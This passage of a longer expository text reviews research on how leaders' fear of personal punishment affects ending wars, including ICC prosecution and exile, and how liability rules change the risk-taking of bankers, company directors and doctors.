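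A losing war can also end without a change of leader. Of the 107 leaders in Croco's data who were in charge when their side's losing war ended, 82 had been in office since it began. Some had no choice because the enemy had won outright, and many of the wars were too short for a new leader to take over. Still, the figure is a reason not to conclude from famous long wars that the leader who starts a war can never end it.

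### Blame or belief?

Culpable leaders might keep fighting simply because they believe in the war. People who start a war usually do, and someone who thinks a war is just and winnable will want to continue even if nobody threatens punishment. Pride could have the same effect. In experiments, psychologists have found that people often put more into a failing project if they chose it themselves. Personality may also matter. A researcher writing for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) found that more narcissistic leaders have longer wars, because they set grander aims and adjust badly to bad news from the front. If such leaders also start more wars, the effect of their personality could be mistaken for an effect of blame.

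Croco also analyzed later leaders separately, since they did not make the original decision to go to war. Among them, the odds of fighting on rather than settling for a loss or a draw were 2.7 times as high for culpable leaders as for the others, and more than six times as high after accounting for the circumstances of the war. This partial test makes it unlikely that the result is due only to the personality or convictions of leaders who start wars.

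However, belief in the war could also explain the decision to keep fighting, because a successor from the same party or cabinet will often share the first leader's view of the war as well as the blame for it. To separate the effects of blame and belief, researchers would need successors who inherited only one of these, and such successors are rare.

The choice of successor isn't random either. Voters who are tired of a war may elect an opposition candidate who promises to end it, and the peace that follows then reflects their tiredness at least as much as the new leader's freedom from blame. Croco tested whether a new leader's culpability could be predicted from recent battlefield performance or from whether the previous leader was removed because of the war. Neither predicted it, but the data covered only 96 new leaders. The estimate for removal is compatible with anything from a cut of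 about four fifths in the odds of a culpable successor to a near doubling of them.

The end of the Korean War has several overlapping explanations. During the 1952 campaign, Eisenhower promised to go to Korea and seek an end to the war. He took office in January 1953 and the two sides signed an armistice in July, as the theory would predict. But Stalin, who had supported the war from Moscow, died in March, and his successors soon began pressing for an end to it. American voters had also grown weary of the war. Because these changes overlapped, we cannot tell how much each one contributed to the armistice.

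Leaders may also be able to shed blame without giving up power. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) propose that a leader can make the foreign minister a scapegoat for a failed war and then concede defeat with less political damage. They found that replacing the foreign minister shortened wars that ended in defeat. This is consistent with fear of blame keeping leaders fighting, but a leader who has already decided to make peace might also want a new minister to negotiate it. The study did not test whether the scapegoating protected the leader.

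A better test of whether leaders keep fighting out of fear or belief would vary what happens to them after they stop fighting. An offer of safety should make a frightened leader more willing to settle, but not a true believer. Research on international prosecution comes closer to such a test, though Krcmaric and others in that field call leaders "culpable" if they are responsible for atrocities, whether or not they started the war.

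### Benjamin Netanyahu and the war in Gaza

Comparisons of many leaders can show that blame for a war is correlated with continuing to fight it. Establishing why one leader kept fighting is harder, as the dispute over Benjamin Netanyahu illustrates. He was prime minister of Israel when Hamas attacked the country on 7 October 2023. By Croco's definition, he is culpable for the war that followed because he was in office when it began, even though Hamas struck first. He had been on trial since 2020 for bribery, fraud and breach of trust, which he denies. Critics, including opposition politicians and some relatives of the Israeli hostages, accused him of prolonging the war to protect himself.

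Critics alleged that continuing the war helped Netanyahu with his trial by keeping him in office. The war's outcome had no direct bearing on the case, since the judges would consider the same evidence either way. But Israeli law allows a prime minister to remain in power while on trial, and critics believed that in office he could more easily bargain with prosecutors, obtain a pardon or weaken the courts. His majority depended on the parties of Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich, who threatened to bring down the government if he ended the war.

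A *New York Times* investigation reported in July 2025 that Netanyahu had been ready to present a ceasefire plan to his cabinet in April 2024, but dropped it when Smotrich threatened to leave. Netanyahu's office rejected the accusation that he had put his own survival first. Critics also point to March 2025, when Israel ended a two-month ceasefire. Ben-Gvir's party, which had quit over that ceasefire, immediately rejoined the coalition. Shortly afterward, the government faced a budget vote that it had to win to avoid an early election.

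Netanyahu's defenders reply that he had good reasons to continue the war. He argued that Hamas would attack again if it kept power in Gaza and that only military pressure would free the hostages. Hamas rejected or delayed several proposals, and American officials at times blamed it for the failure of the talks. His supporters add that Israel severely weakened Hezbollah, Hamas's ally in Lebanon, in the autumn of 2024, and might not have done so if he had stopped fighting that spring. He also accepted a ceasefire in January 2025, although he lost Ben-Gvir's support by doing so, and another in October 2025 over the objections of both far-right parties. The war delayed some of his court hearings, but he began testifying in December 2024 while the fighting continued.

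Most of these events fit more than one explanation. Netanyahu may have accepted the January ceasefire because he was less afraid for his coalition than critics thought, or because Donald Trump, who was about to take office, was pressing for a deal that did not yet commit Israel to ending the war. Israel's return to war in March helped the coalition, but it also came after talks on the next stage of the ceasefire broke down. Netanyahu had another personal reason to delay ending the war. Many Israelis wanted an independent inquiry into the failures that allowed the October attack, and he maintained that it should wait until the war was over.

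There is fairly strong evidence that Netanyahu's concern for his coalition influenced some of his decisions. The evidence that his criminal trial did so is weaker, because a prime minister facing no charges would also have wanted to keep his majority. Isolating the trial's effect would require knowing what he would have done with the same coalition and the same record on 7 October but no charges.

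## Prosecution abroad and the loss of a safe way out

A leader who is afraid to end a war may still stop if there is somewhere safe to go. Exit options, such as safe retirement, exile and amnesty, let leaders stop fighting or give up power without severe personal punishment. Idi Amin had such an option when the Tanzanian army closed in on him in 1979. His government had killed about 300,000 Ugandans, but he flew out with his family and later settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia. His days there included a swim at one hotel, a massage at another and lunch at a third, according to a journalist's description repeated in *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric, 2020).

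Exile protects a ruler who gives up power better than a new government's promise of safety does. Once the ruler has given up the army, nothing forces the government to keep its promise, but a ruler in another country is out of its reach. Exile can therefore end a war that would otherwise continue until somebody captured or killed the ruler, although it also lets mass murderers go free.

Since the 1990s, courts have made this kind of retirement less safe. The UN set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and some national courts began to try foreigners for atrocities committed abroad. The permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in The Hague in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute. It can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes if the crimes took place in a member state, a member state's citizen committed them, or the UN Security Council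 refers the case. Heads of state have no immunity there, but the court depends on governments to make arrests.

The court deals mainly with how people fight wars, not with who starts them. Since 2018 it has also had a limited power to try leaders for aggression, but it had brought no such case by the end of 2025. Researchers who study these courts therefore base leaders' culpability on atrocities.

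### One threat, two effects

Suppose a ruler who is losing a civil war counts capture as a loss of 100 and comfortable exile as a loss of 20. By the threshold formula used earlier for starting a war, the ruler will fight on only if the chance of winning is above 80%. If exile would probably lead to a foreign prison, and so counts as a loss of 80, the ruler will fight on with any chance above 20%.

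The same threat may also deter a ruler from ordering a first massacre. Suppose foreign courts pursue only rulers who have ordered one. A massacre would then lower the value of fleeing by 60. If the ruler sees a 30% chance of having to flee one day, the expected loss is 18, which may be enough to prevent the massacre. But the threat does little to restrain a ruler who has already ordered one, because a second massacre adds little to a sentence that would probably last for life, and the ruler has also lost a good reason to leave.

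In practice, the danger of arrest begins when a ruler gives up power. A sitting head of state is very difficult to arrest because he or she commands an army, but an exile can be arrested if the host country cooperates, and the host usually has little to gain from protecting a fallen ruler. Charles Taylor of Liberia resigned in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, whose president announced that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Human rights groups and Western governments then pressured Nigeria, and President George W. Bush refused to meet its president until Taylor was in custody. Nigeria gave way in 2006, and a UN-backed court later sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

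Some of the governments that pressed Nigeria had helped to arrange Taylor's exile. Other rulers could conclude that an offer of exile is good only as long as the host can resist pressure. Some hosts had already become more cautious. Human Rights Watch (2001) noted that Panama, which had taken in several fallen rulers, refused to shelter Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's former intelligence chief.

If this account is right, unpopular rulers who have not committed atrocities should still be willing to leave. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled to Saudi Arabia in January 2011 after a few weeks of protests. Muammar Gaddafi fought on in Libya until rebels killed him that October, although several countries had offered him refuge. Krcmaric sees the contrast as support for the theory, since Gaddafi was under an ICC warrant and Ben Ali was not. But Gaddafi also had better military prospects, because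 much of Libya's army fought for him, while Tunisia's would not fight for Ben Ali.

### Exile, war and mass killing after 1998

Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London in October 1998 was the first time a state had arrested another country's former leader for international crimes. Krcmaric treats it as a kind of natural experiment that abruptly changed other rulers' expectations. Those rulers had no part in the arrest and little reason to expect it.

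In an early draft, *The Price of Justice* (2014), Krcmaric counted leaders as culpable once state forces under them had begun a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. Krcmaric then used the Archigos records, extended to 2010, to compare culpable leaders' yearly chance of going into exile with that of other leaders who faced similar wars and uprisings.

In the published version, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), Krcmaric reports that culpable and other leaders went into exile at virtually identical rates before 1998. Afterwards, culpable leaders were about six times less likely to do so. According to the draft, the rate for other leaders hardly changed, so the drop did not reflect a general decline in exile. Krcmaric also used a method that finds the sharpest break in culpable leaders' exile rate without specifying a year in advance. It identified 1997, the last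 year before the arrest.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because few leaders go into exile in any year. The draft's estimate is compatible with a fall in the odds of exile of anywhere from about a third to 98%.

Krcmaric also found that civil wars since 1998 have lasted longer under culpable leaders than under other leaders, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence that exile rates changed. In the draft, a war's estimated chance of ending at any given time was 48% lower under culpable leaders after 1998 and 21% lower before then. Only the later figure is statistically significant. The theory concerns the change between the two periods, however, and that change could easily be due to chance.

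Mass killing also became rarer. *The Justice Dilemma* reports that leaders since 1998 have been over six times less likely to begin a mass killing than earlier leaders, while the 2015 dissertation behind the book, which has the same title, put the figure at about five. Here Krcmaric compares all leaders before 1998 with all leaders since, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the difference.

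Governments also adopted the Rome Statute in July 1998, three months before Pinochet's arrest. In a draft, Krcmaric dismissed the statute as an explanation because the new court could not try crimes committed before 2002 and had no means of enforcement, but his book treats the two events together as the turning point. It matters little which frightened rulers more, since both raised the risk of prosecution.

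Changes that had less to do with courts could account for much of the fall in mass killing. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, so brutal rulers had to fear foreign air forces as well as prosecution. That year the UN also began giving peacekeepers explicit orders to protect civilians. The earlier period included the Cold War, when the superpowers armed governments that killed on a huge scale, and the violent break-up of Yugoslavia. These changes explain the exile result less easily, because they would have had to deter culpable leaders from going into exile without affecting other leaders.

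The end of the Cold War might have done that, since a superpower then had less reason to shelter a disgraced ally. In 1986 Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines had flown to Hawaii on an American military aircraft. Krcmaric checked this by looking only at 1989 to 1997 and again found no difference between culpable leaders and others. But exile is so rare that a real difference could go unnoticed in nine years of data.

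Another difficulty is that if fear of prosecution stops cautious rulers from committing atrocities, those who still commit them will be unusually bold and may prefer to fight to the end anyway. Krcmaric modeled the decisions to kill and to flee together and found no sign of this, but with so few exiles, the test could have missed it.

### The International Criminal Court and the length of civil wars

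Krcmaric compares two periods, while Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, compares wars with and without ICC involvement. The data cover conflicts between governments and rebel groups in 48 countries during the court's first eleven years. Prorok found no evidence that the court's examinations, investigations or warrants helped to end wars. The court's involvement made wars longer only where leaders had relatively little to fear at home.

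A hypothetical example shows why the danger at home matters. Suppose we rate the harm to a leader as 5 for quiet retirement, 50 for a foreign prison and 100 for execution. If a leader could expect to retire quietly after a settlement, a warrant raises the harm from making peace from 5 to 50. A leader who expects enemies at home to execute him loses nothing because of the warrant, and surrendering to the court would halve the harm he faces.

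A foreign trial can be safer for a leader than staying at home. In *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (Just Security, 2025), a summary of this research, Prorok points out that the court cannot impose the death penalty, has to respect the rights of the accused and usually gives fairly short sentences. Punishment at home may mean torture or death. Bosco Ntaganda, a commander of the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo, walked into the American embassy in Rwanda in March 2013 and asked to go to The Hague. He had been under an ICC warrant for years, but a split in M23 had recently put his life in danger. Ali Kushayb, a militia leader in Darfur, surrendered in 2020 after his protector, President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, lost power.

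"Mild" is relative here, since the court sentenced Ntaganda to 30 years in prison and Kushayb to 20. After Ntaganda left, M23 fought on under a rival commander until the army and UN troops defeated it later in 2013, and it took up arms again in 2021.

Surrendering to the court may also be more useful as a refuge for militia commanders than for heads of state. As of 2014, according to Krcmaric, no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international criminal court. In 2006 the political scientist Michael Gilligan used a formal model to argue that the court would not prolong the rule of brutal dictators, because other states would refuse a ruler asylum only when they knew that he would surrender to the court instead. Krcmaric replied that states also refuse asylum because powerful governments punish them for sheltering a culpable leader.

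Prorok's finding could arise because prosecutors tend to step into the worst wars, which may be hard to end anyway. Prorok tried to account for this statistically and still found the effect. The effect also depended on whether leaders were in danger at home, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. If the court had merely picked wars that were hard to end, its involvement should have gone with longer wars whether or not leaders faced that danger.

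The court can also weaken amnesties. Uganda's government offered one to Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, in 2006, but the court maintained that Uganda was still obliged to help arrest him. In April 2008 Kony did not show up to sign a peace agreement, reportedly because he feared arrest. In 2001 a regional court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, ruled that Peru's amnesty laws violated the American Convention on Human Rights, so rulers who stay at home cannot fully rely on an amnesty either.

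Colombia shows that peace may be possible without a full amnesty. Prorok notes that the ICC complicated the talks with the FARC rebels by ruling out a full amnesty. The 2016 agreement instead created a special tribunal, where those who fully confess to serious crimes receive five to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison. The ICC's prosecutor closed the examination of Colombia in 2021, leaving such cases to the country's own courts. In September 2025, the tribunal sentenced seven former FARC commanders to the maximum of eight years. The punishment was light enough for the commanders to prefer it to more years of war.

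### Does the court reduce atrocities?

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons, 2016) examines whether governments and rebels deliberately killed fewer civilians once the court had jurisdiction over them. It covers 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, along with 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011.

Governments that had ratified the Rome Statute killed an estimated 47% fewer civilians than similar governments that had not. There were also fewer killings after the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had been more active, and in countries that had strengthened their own laws against international crimes.

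A government that is already becoming less violent may be more willing to ratify. Jo and Simmons therefore compared countries that were alike in other ways that affect ratification, and got similar results. They acknowledge that these countries may still have differed in ways nobody recorded. The estimate also rests on a small part of the data, since governments deliberately killed civilians in only about a tenth of the yearly records. In an article for OpenGlobalRights, they judged the evidence just strong enough to justify international support for the court.

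Jo and Simmons use these findings against the court's critics. They find it odd to argue that the court is too weak to deter crimes but credible enough to frighten leaders into fighting on. The objection is fair if both claims are about the same leader at the same time, but the risk of prosecution changes. A ruler who feels secure may see only a 5% chance of ever having to flee. In the earlier example, a massacre would carry an expected loss of just 3, which probably won't prevent it. Years later, with rebels in the suburbs, the same ruler is almost certain to lose power and faces nearly the full 60. A court could therefore be too weak to deter the massacre but strong enough to keep the ruler from leaving later.

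Krcmaric and Prorok both think that prosecution deters atrocities but also prolongs some wars. If the threat of prosecution is strong enough to halve government killings, as Jo and Simmons find, it probably also affects some decisions about whether to surrender.

Researchers disagree about whom the court deters. Jo and Simmons found that it deters governments more than rebels. But a review by Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, cites work by McAllister on African civil wars suggesting that the court may deter only rebels, who have been easier to arrest. Broache and Kore, also cited there, found that the court's involvement may make sexual violence by government forces worse.

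Individual cases are no clearer. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese rebel leader, of using child soldiers. Jo and Simmons report that the rebel group M23 then promised to respect the laws of war and seems to have committed fewer crimes. But Dancy cites a study by Broache that associates the conviction with more child recruitment and more atrocities. The same study associates Bosco Ntaganda's surrender the next year with less violence.

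At least some commanders take notice of the court. In 2002 the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum gathered 90 of his commanders to warn them that it might one day prosecute them. But atrocities can also fall for reasons other than personal fear. Jo and Simmons distinguish prosecutorial deterrence, which is fear of trial and punishment, from social deterrence, which is fear of informal consequences such as losing aid or public support. Among governments that had ratified the statute, those receiving more foreign aid killed fewer civilians. Losing aid hurts a whole country, and a ruler may feel little of it personally.

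Dancy goes further and argues that international courts prevent violence mostly by expressing norms. Countries whose citizens had received more and longer sentences from these courts saw less atrocity-level violence over time. If Dancy is right about the cause, much of the courts' success is weak evidence about whether personal exposure changes leaders' choices. The evidence on exile is more relevant, because a leader's choice of where to live depends directly on what is likely to happen to them there.

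### Rebels with bases abroad

More than half of rebel groups have a presence in a foreign country, so their leaders may face prosecution both there and at home. Kim's 2026 working paper, *The Double Bind of International Justice*, argues that rebels' response depends on where prosecution is likely. If it is likely only in the host country, where the rebels have their bases, they have a reason to go home and make a deal. Kim expects them to kill more civilians first, to strengthen their bargaining position. If prosecution is likely in both countries, a deal offers no safety, so the rebels keep fighting but avoid atrocities that would attract attention.

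The table shows what Kim's estimates imply about how quickly wars ended, depending on which countries had ratified the Rome Statute.

| Ratified by | Rate at which wars ended, compared with neither |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 1 |
| Home country only | 3.4 times |
| Host country only | 2.5 times |
| Both countries | 0.9 times |

Kim concludes that legal pressure on one side shortens wars and pressure on both sides prolongs them. The figures support the first claim, but they support the second only when compared with pressure on one side. When both countries had ratified the statute, wars ended at almost the same rate as when neither had. The comparison with the "neither" group is rough because no country could ratify before 1998. That group includes every war since 1946 that ended before then, and those wars differed from later ones in many ways.

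The evidence that pressure in the host country alone increases violence against civilians is weak. When only the host had ratified, estimated civilian deaths were lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Trials of foreigners in the host country were associated with more deaths when the ICC was not investigating the rebels' home country, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. There is better evidence that rebels kill fewer civilians when both countries apply pressure. When the home country had ratified, ratification by the host was associated with about 147 fewer civilian deaths per rebel group per year.

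Kim also found that wars ended sooner when the ICC was investigating the home country and the host was holding no such trials. Prorok found that wars lasted longer where leaders were safe at home. The results may be compatible, because Kim studied only rebels with foreign bases and did not separate leaders by how much punishment they faced at home. Still, the difference between them is a reason not to treat either as a general rule.

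### Leaders under warrant

Sitting leaders have so far coped fairly well with the ICC. Omar al-Bashir ruled Sudan for ten years after the court issued a warrant for his arrest in 2009, and the officers who overthrew him kept him in Sudan. Prosecution can also help a politician at home. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto won Kenya's 2013 election while facing ICC charges, after campaigning against what they called foreign intervention. The cases against both later collapsed.

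The court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit that August in South Africa, a member of the court, but visited Mongolia, another member, in September 2024 without being arrested. Two months later the court issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu over the war in Gaza. He visited Hungary, also a member, in April 2025. Hungary welcomed him and announced that it would leave the court.

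Krcmaric's theory applies less directly to such leaders, because they can end a war abroad without giving up power. Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms for Kosovo in June 1999, days after the Yugoslavia tribunal announced charges against him, and kept governing in Belgrade. He was tried in The Hague only after he lost power the next year. A warrant gives such leaders a strong reason to stay in office, but it gives them a reason to keep fighting only if peace would threaten their hold on power.

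Former leaders are easier to arrest than sitting ones. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Rodrigo Duterte, who had been president until 2022, and sent him to The Hague to face charges over killings in his war on drugs. He had withdrawn the Philippines from the International Criminal Court in 2019, but it kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes. He lost his protection at home after his family's alliance broke down with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., whose father was the ruler who escaped to Hawaii.

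Exile has not disappeared either. In *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric used Bashar al-Assad of Syria as an example of a leader who kept fighting because he had no safe retreat, but Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels reached Damascus. Four months earlier, Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh had fled to India after security forces killed hundreds of protesters. A Bangladeshi court sentenced her to death in her absence in November 2025, but India had not returned her by the end of that year. Neither Russia nor India belongs to the ICC, and both are much harder to pressure than Nigeria was. Culpable leaders may therefore still be able to flee if a powerful state will take them.

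The court is also under pressure. Russia has issued arrest warrants for some of the court's officials, and in 2025 the United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor and several judges. Krcmaric's theory predicts that if leaders come to expect less enforcement, they will commit more atrocities but also be more willing to go into exile.

Governments can still offer safety in a peace deal, but they cannot easily guarantee it. In November 2025 an American draft plan for ending the war in Ukraine proposed a full amnesty for everyone involved. Such an amnesty would not bind the ICC. The UN Security Council can suspend a case, but only for a year at a time, so a leader who relied on this would need the Council to keep renewing the suspension.

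## Personal liability of bankers, directors and doctors

A bank chief executive who makes a bad decision may face a lawsuit, a fine, a ban from the industry or the loss of personal wealth. These penalties are milder than the coups and international arrest warrants that rulers risk, but most people who run risky organisations face something like them. Researchers can also isolate their effects more easily in some cases, because legislatures have changed the liability of one group of bankers or doctors but not that of a similar group.

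### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

In nineteenth-century New England, how much a banker could lose depended partly on when he married. Under common law, much of a wife's property passed to her husband, and his creditors could take it. The states then passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. A banker who married before the change could lose both his own fortune and his wife's if he went bankrupt, while one who married after it could lose only his own.

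In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

A profitable bank was worth as much to a banker under either law, but the laws changed how much he could lose. In the simple model used earlier for wars, having less to lose and the same amount to gain should make a decision-maker bolder, and the bankers apparently did become bolder.

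Wedding dates aren't random, and bankers who married later were probably younger on average, which might have made them bolder regardless of their liability. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which youth doesn't easily explain. Koudijs and colleagues also found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment, so the extra risk does not seem to have brought much benefit.

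### Shareholders who owed more than they had invested

Most American bank shareholders at the time had double liability. If a bank failed, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and could owe up to another $100 to the bank's creditors. Under ordinary limited liability, the holder would have lost only the share.

An invented example shows why this matters most when a bank is already in trouble. Shareholders paid 20 into a bank, and losses have reduced its capital to 10. The bank can now take a gamble that has an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 40, and so loses 10 on average.

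| Shareholders' liability | Their result if it succeeds | Their result if it fails | Creditors' loss if it fails | Shareholders' average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | +20 | −10 | 30 | +5 |
| Double | +20 | −30 | 10 | −5 |
| Unlimited | +20 | −40 | 0 | −10 |

With limited liability, the shareholders want to gamble because creditors would bear most of the loss. The temptation grows as the bank weakens. If its capital had fallen to 2, shareholders with limited liability would gain 9 on average by gambling, while those with double liability would still lose 1. Limited liability resembles truncated punishment, because shareholders have nothing more to lose once their shares are worthless.

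Evidence from the early twentieth century fits this reasoning. Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, studied American banks from 1900 to 1915 and found that those under stricter liability rules held a smaller share of risky assets. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when the urge to gamble is strongest in the example. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports that British banks took less risk when their shareholders would owe more if the bank failed.

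*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states with different liability rules during the Great Depression. Distress was 29% more common among banks with limited liability. Distress included closing, suspending business temporarily, selling to another bank or having to replace lost capital.

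Differences between the states' economies probably don't explain the result. Nationally regulated banks had double liability everywhere, and the result held when the researchers used these banks to account for local conditions. The shareholders' extra money couldn't have kept a bank open either, because they owed it only after the bank failed. Double liability must therefore have worked by changing what people did before a failure.

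It is less clear whether bankers or depositors changed their behaviour. In 1928 the banks with limited liability had neither borrowed more nor held less cash. They may have made riskier loans that their accounts did not show, or taken bigger risks after their first losses in the hope of recovering them. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money from banks whose shareholders would not have to help repay them, and a run can cause even a careful bank to fail.

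Other studies have produced conflicting results. Aldunate and colleagues cite work by Grossman (2001), who found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) found that limited liability was associated with less volatile assets among New York City banks between 1929 and 1933. One possible reason is that depositors who can rely on the shareholders' wealth watch a bank less closely and let it take more risks. The Depression study by Aldunate and colleagues deserves more weight than the state-level comparisons because it follows individual banks and matches them with similar ones nearby. Still, the conflicting results make it unsafe to apply the 29% figure to other times and places.

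Double liability was repealed after 1933, partly because of resentment that many shareholders who had to pay during the Depression had played no part in running the banks. Those shareholders could do little to prevent their losses, whereas managers usually owned a good deal of stock and could change how the bank behaved.

### Closing a bank before it fails

In a study of the Panic of 1893, an American banking crisis, Anderson, Choi and Rhee found that banks were more conservative and less likely to fail when their presidents had more to lose personally.

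*Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) examines how California's state banks, whose shareholders had unlimited liability, closed during and after the same panic. The usual measures of a bank's health predicted which banks were forced to close, but not which closed voluntarily. Voluntary closures depended on how exposed and how rich the managers were, and on how risky the local economy was. Exposed managers seem to have wound up their banks in an orderly way before losses could reach their own fortunes.

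Wartime leaders who fear punishment often keep fighting, probably because stopping a war is less safe for them than closing a bank is for a banker. A banker who closes a bank while it is still solvent can repay every depositor and keep what is left, but one who waits may lose everything.

The California bankers' caution harmed other people. *Choosing To Fail* also concludes that this kind of liability magnified the fall in lending during downturns. A banker who refuses loans to stay safe may leave a sound business without credit when the business needs it most.

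Many American investment banks began as partnerships whose partners were personally liable for the firm's debts. Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026), in *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*, found that after these banks switched to limited liability, they began selling shares for more uncertain companies and bonds for borrowers with lower credit ratings. Companies that went public through them had to sell their shares at larger discounts. But the researchers found no decline in the quality of the companies, so some of the risks the partners had refused may have been worth taking.

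### Bank chiefs in 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bankers who had gambled with other people's money. If that fully explained the crisis, banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth invested in them should have done better.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested the effect of chief executives' financial exposure at 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had a stake of about $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers about $912 million. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to a rival in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September.

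Across all the banks, those whose chiefs had more at stake did worse. The researchers measured the stake as the dollars a chief would gain if the share price rose by 1%. A stake one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The pattern held when the researchers excluded the investment banks, so Cayne and Fuld do not account for it. However, they found no clear relationship when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares. It is therefore safer to conclude that large stakes failed to protect the banks than that they caused the losses.

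The bank chief executives do not appear to have seen the crisis coming. If they had expected their banks to fail, they would presumably have sold their shares, but more than three quarters reported no sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had hedged their holdings. They lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, although the median loss was only about $5 million. Fear of such losses could not have made them more careful if they didn't believe the losses were likely.

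The executives' losses also need to be compared with their earlier gains. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. They lost fortunes when their firms collapsed, but they could keep this money. This weakens the claim that they had everything to lose, though it doesn't prove that they gambled knowingly.

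### What shares expose their holders to

Giving leaders shares can be a poor way to make them careful, because shares also increase what they gain from taking risks. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a chief executive who owns 1% of a bank has a bias of 1 relative to the other shareholders and will tend to want the same risks they do. But if the bank fails badly enough, much of the loss falls on its creditors, taxpayers and people who lose their jobs in the resulting recession, rather than on the shareholders.

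In the example of the failing bank, limited liability made the gamble worth 5 to the shareholders as a group, so a chief executive with 1% of the shares would expect to gain 0.05 and one with 10% would expect 0.5. The larger stake gives the second chief executive a stronger reason to take a gamble that loses money overall. But a larger stake could have the opposite effect on someone who had most of their wealth in the bank and dreaded losing it.

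Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that the chief executives with the largest stakes took risks they believed were good for shareholders. If so, the crisis is evidence against the idea that owning shares makes bankers cautious, but it provides little evidence about liability beyond the value of their shares. The marital property laws and double liability changed bankers' possible losses but not their possible gains. Studies in which only the loss varies mostly find that exposure makes bankers more careful.

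### Insurance and indemnities

Making directors liable by law may not expose them personally, because their company can take over the cost. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, personally liable for approving its sale after a meeting of about two hours. The following year Delaware, where many large American companies are legally based, allowed companies to free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. In 2022 the state extended similar protection to senior executives.

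Companies can also agree to indemnify directors, which means paying their legal costs and many kinds of settlement. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when the company is bankrupt or legally barred from paying. The company usually buys the policy, so shareholders bear the cost. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court ruling, and most cases settle before then.

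Together these protections remove most of the financial risk for outside directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner searched 25 years of American records and found only 13 cases in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. The best-known cases followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A lawsuit can still take up directors' time and damage their reputations.

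Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002) studied American companies that had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Companies that had bought more liability insurance for their directors and officers performed worse over the next three years. The likely explanation is that managers who knew their shares were overpriced expected lawsuits and bought more cover, not that the insurance made companies take worse risks.

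Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) found that Canadian companies with more liability insurance for their directors and officers tended to pay higher prices for takeovers, and that their share prices did worse when they announced them. They attribute this to moral hazard. This is more direct evidence than a company's general performance because it concerns a particular kind of risky decision, but a weak board might both buy generous insurance and approve bad takeovers.

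Studying changes in state law avoids this problem, since companies don't choose when those changes happen. Lin, Liu and Manso (2021) examined laws in 23 American states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. After these laws passed, companies spent more on research and produced more patents, including more highly cited ones. The threat of lawsuits had apparently discouraged some useful risks.

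### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that liability can make people too careful. A doctor who skips a scan and misses a tumour may be sued, but if the doctor orders the scan and it finds nothing, the patient or an insurer pays for it. The doctor therefore bears part of the loss from too little care but hardly any of the expense of too much. Care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits is called defensive medicine.

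To measure how liability affects doctors' decisions, a researcher needs to know what doctors would do if nobody could sue them. The American military comes close to providing this comparison. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their spouses and children can. Everyone, including soldiers, can sue over negligent treatment in civilian hospitals.

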